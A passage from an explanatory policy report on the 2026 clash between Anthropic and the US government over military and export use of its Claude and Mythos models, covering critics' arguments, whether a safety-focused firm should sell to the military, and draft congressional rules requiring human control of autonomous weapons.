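Other critics blame the company's warnings more than its proposals. *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (Ars Technica, 2026) cites a Financial Times count which found that about five of every 1,000 words Anthropic and Amodei used during the year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, said Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) reports that Sacks defended the order by saying Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos's cyber abilities.

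The word count shows that Anthropic warned more often, but it can't show that the warnings caused the order, which followed a specific report from Amazon. The warnings probably made the order easier to justify, but that isn't a good reason for a company to keep quiet about real dangers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but still called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI.

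The government has been inconsistent too. Its June memorandum said no supplier should be able to cut American forces off from AI they depend on. As Just Security pointed out, the government's order a week later made Anthropic cut off allied governments in the same way, including some that were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

### Should a safety-focused company sell to the military at all?

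Some critics think Anthropic promised too little. The campaign group PauseAI gave the company credit for holding its red lines, but in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* it called them the bare minimum and said the safety promise Anthropic loosened that week mattered more. The group argued that if the company with the strongest voluntary policy couldn't keep it, no company's promises could replace binding law. It wants national regulation and eventually a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons. PauseAI overstated part of its case by writing that Amodei had called his own AI "incompatible with democratic values", when he had said that about using AI for mass surveillance.

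Amodei also wants binding rules, and he thinks AI companies need stronger internal checks than most private firms have. He points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Outsiders would have more reason to rely on the trust if they could see it overrule the executives on an important decision.

A stricter policy would be to sell nothing to the military, which is roughly what Google's engineers wanted in 2018, and there are good arguments for it. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and its weapons ban still allowed a model to be used to help choose targets. Outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon keeps to a clause in a classified contract, but they are much more likely to find out whether a company has defence contracts at all. Abstaining also avoids Thayer's objection, because soldiers never come to depend on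 the product.

Safety work may make this question harder to avoid. The Internet Governance Project noted that careful analysis, reliability and the ability to run inside a customer's own secure network make Claude both safer for civilians and more useful in war. A developer that improves those qualities to reduce accidents also improves a military tool, regardless of its usage policy.

Amodei favors selling because he thinks democracies may otherwise lose to autocracies. In his June essay he compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, withholding a much better model could be dangerous. But when other companies have models nearly as good, the military can use those instead, so a refusal to sell does little to weaken it or to prevent misuse. The remaining benefit of refusing is that the company takes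 no part in uses it can't monitor.

A complete ban would also be hard to define. It might rule out defence-funded work to find flaws in hospital software, yet fail to cover an officer using an ordinary commercial subscription. A company could instead sell defensive cybersecurity and stay out of targeting and intelligence analysis. That policy is easier to defend than a promise to supervise classified operations, although the government could still try to override it with the Defense Production Act.

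### What Congress would settle

The annual defence bill is the main chance to replace some of these private limits with public ones. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on June 10. The draft tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous technology, and it largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons. It would also write into law several rules for them:

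- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and commanders must be able to take ultimate responsibility for it.
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must test weapons in realistic conditions and keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
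- Nobody may use AI to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Much of the language came from a Democratic bill that the committee's Republican majority accepted, and substantial parts came from another bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

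A statute would give these rules a firmer basis than Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. It would also cover every supplier without renegotiation, since a new legal limit automatically narrows every "any lawful use" clause.

The draft still leaves a lot to the Pentagon. The current directive doesn't clearly define "appropriate levels of human judgment," and although the draft adds detail, officials would still decide how much judgment is appropriate. The Pentagon's testing office would have more work, even though a budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid AI from helping to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the draft doesn't.

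Domestic surveillance is the largest gap. The committee's text is less specific about it than proposals from other Democratic senators, so contracts could still govern the analysis of purchased data about Americans. In his June essay, Amodei asks Congress to close that loophole and to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, though he accepts that democracies may need them against foreign enemies. A statute with those terms would restrict surveillance more than Anthropic's contract did, because it would bind agencies that had never bought Claude.

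The House Armed Services Committee has published a subcommittee draft that includes an AI incident reporting programme, a framework for deploying models rapidly and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put robust safeguards in the final bill. The Institute for Law & AI counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the previous year's act, but many of them were meant to speed up adoption.

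If the Senate's weapons rules become law, Anthropic's two bans will need different justifications. Congress will have considered autonomous weapons and allowed them under human supervision, so a supplier with a stricter ban would have to justify it with evidence that its model isn't reliable enough, and drop the ban once the model passes suitable tests. The surveillance ban would keep its original justification until Congress settles the question of purchased data.
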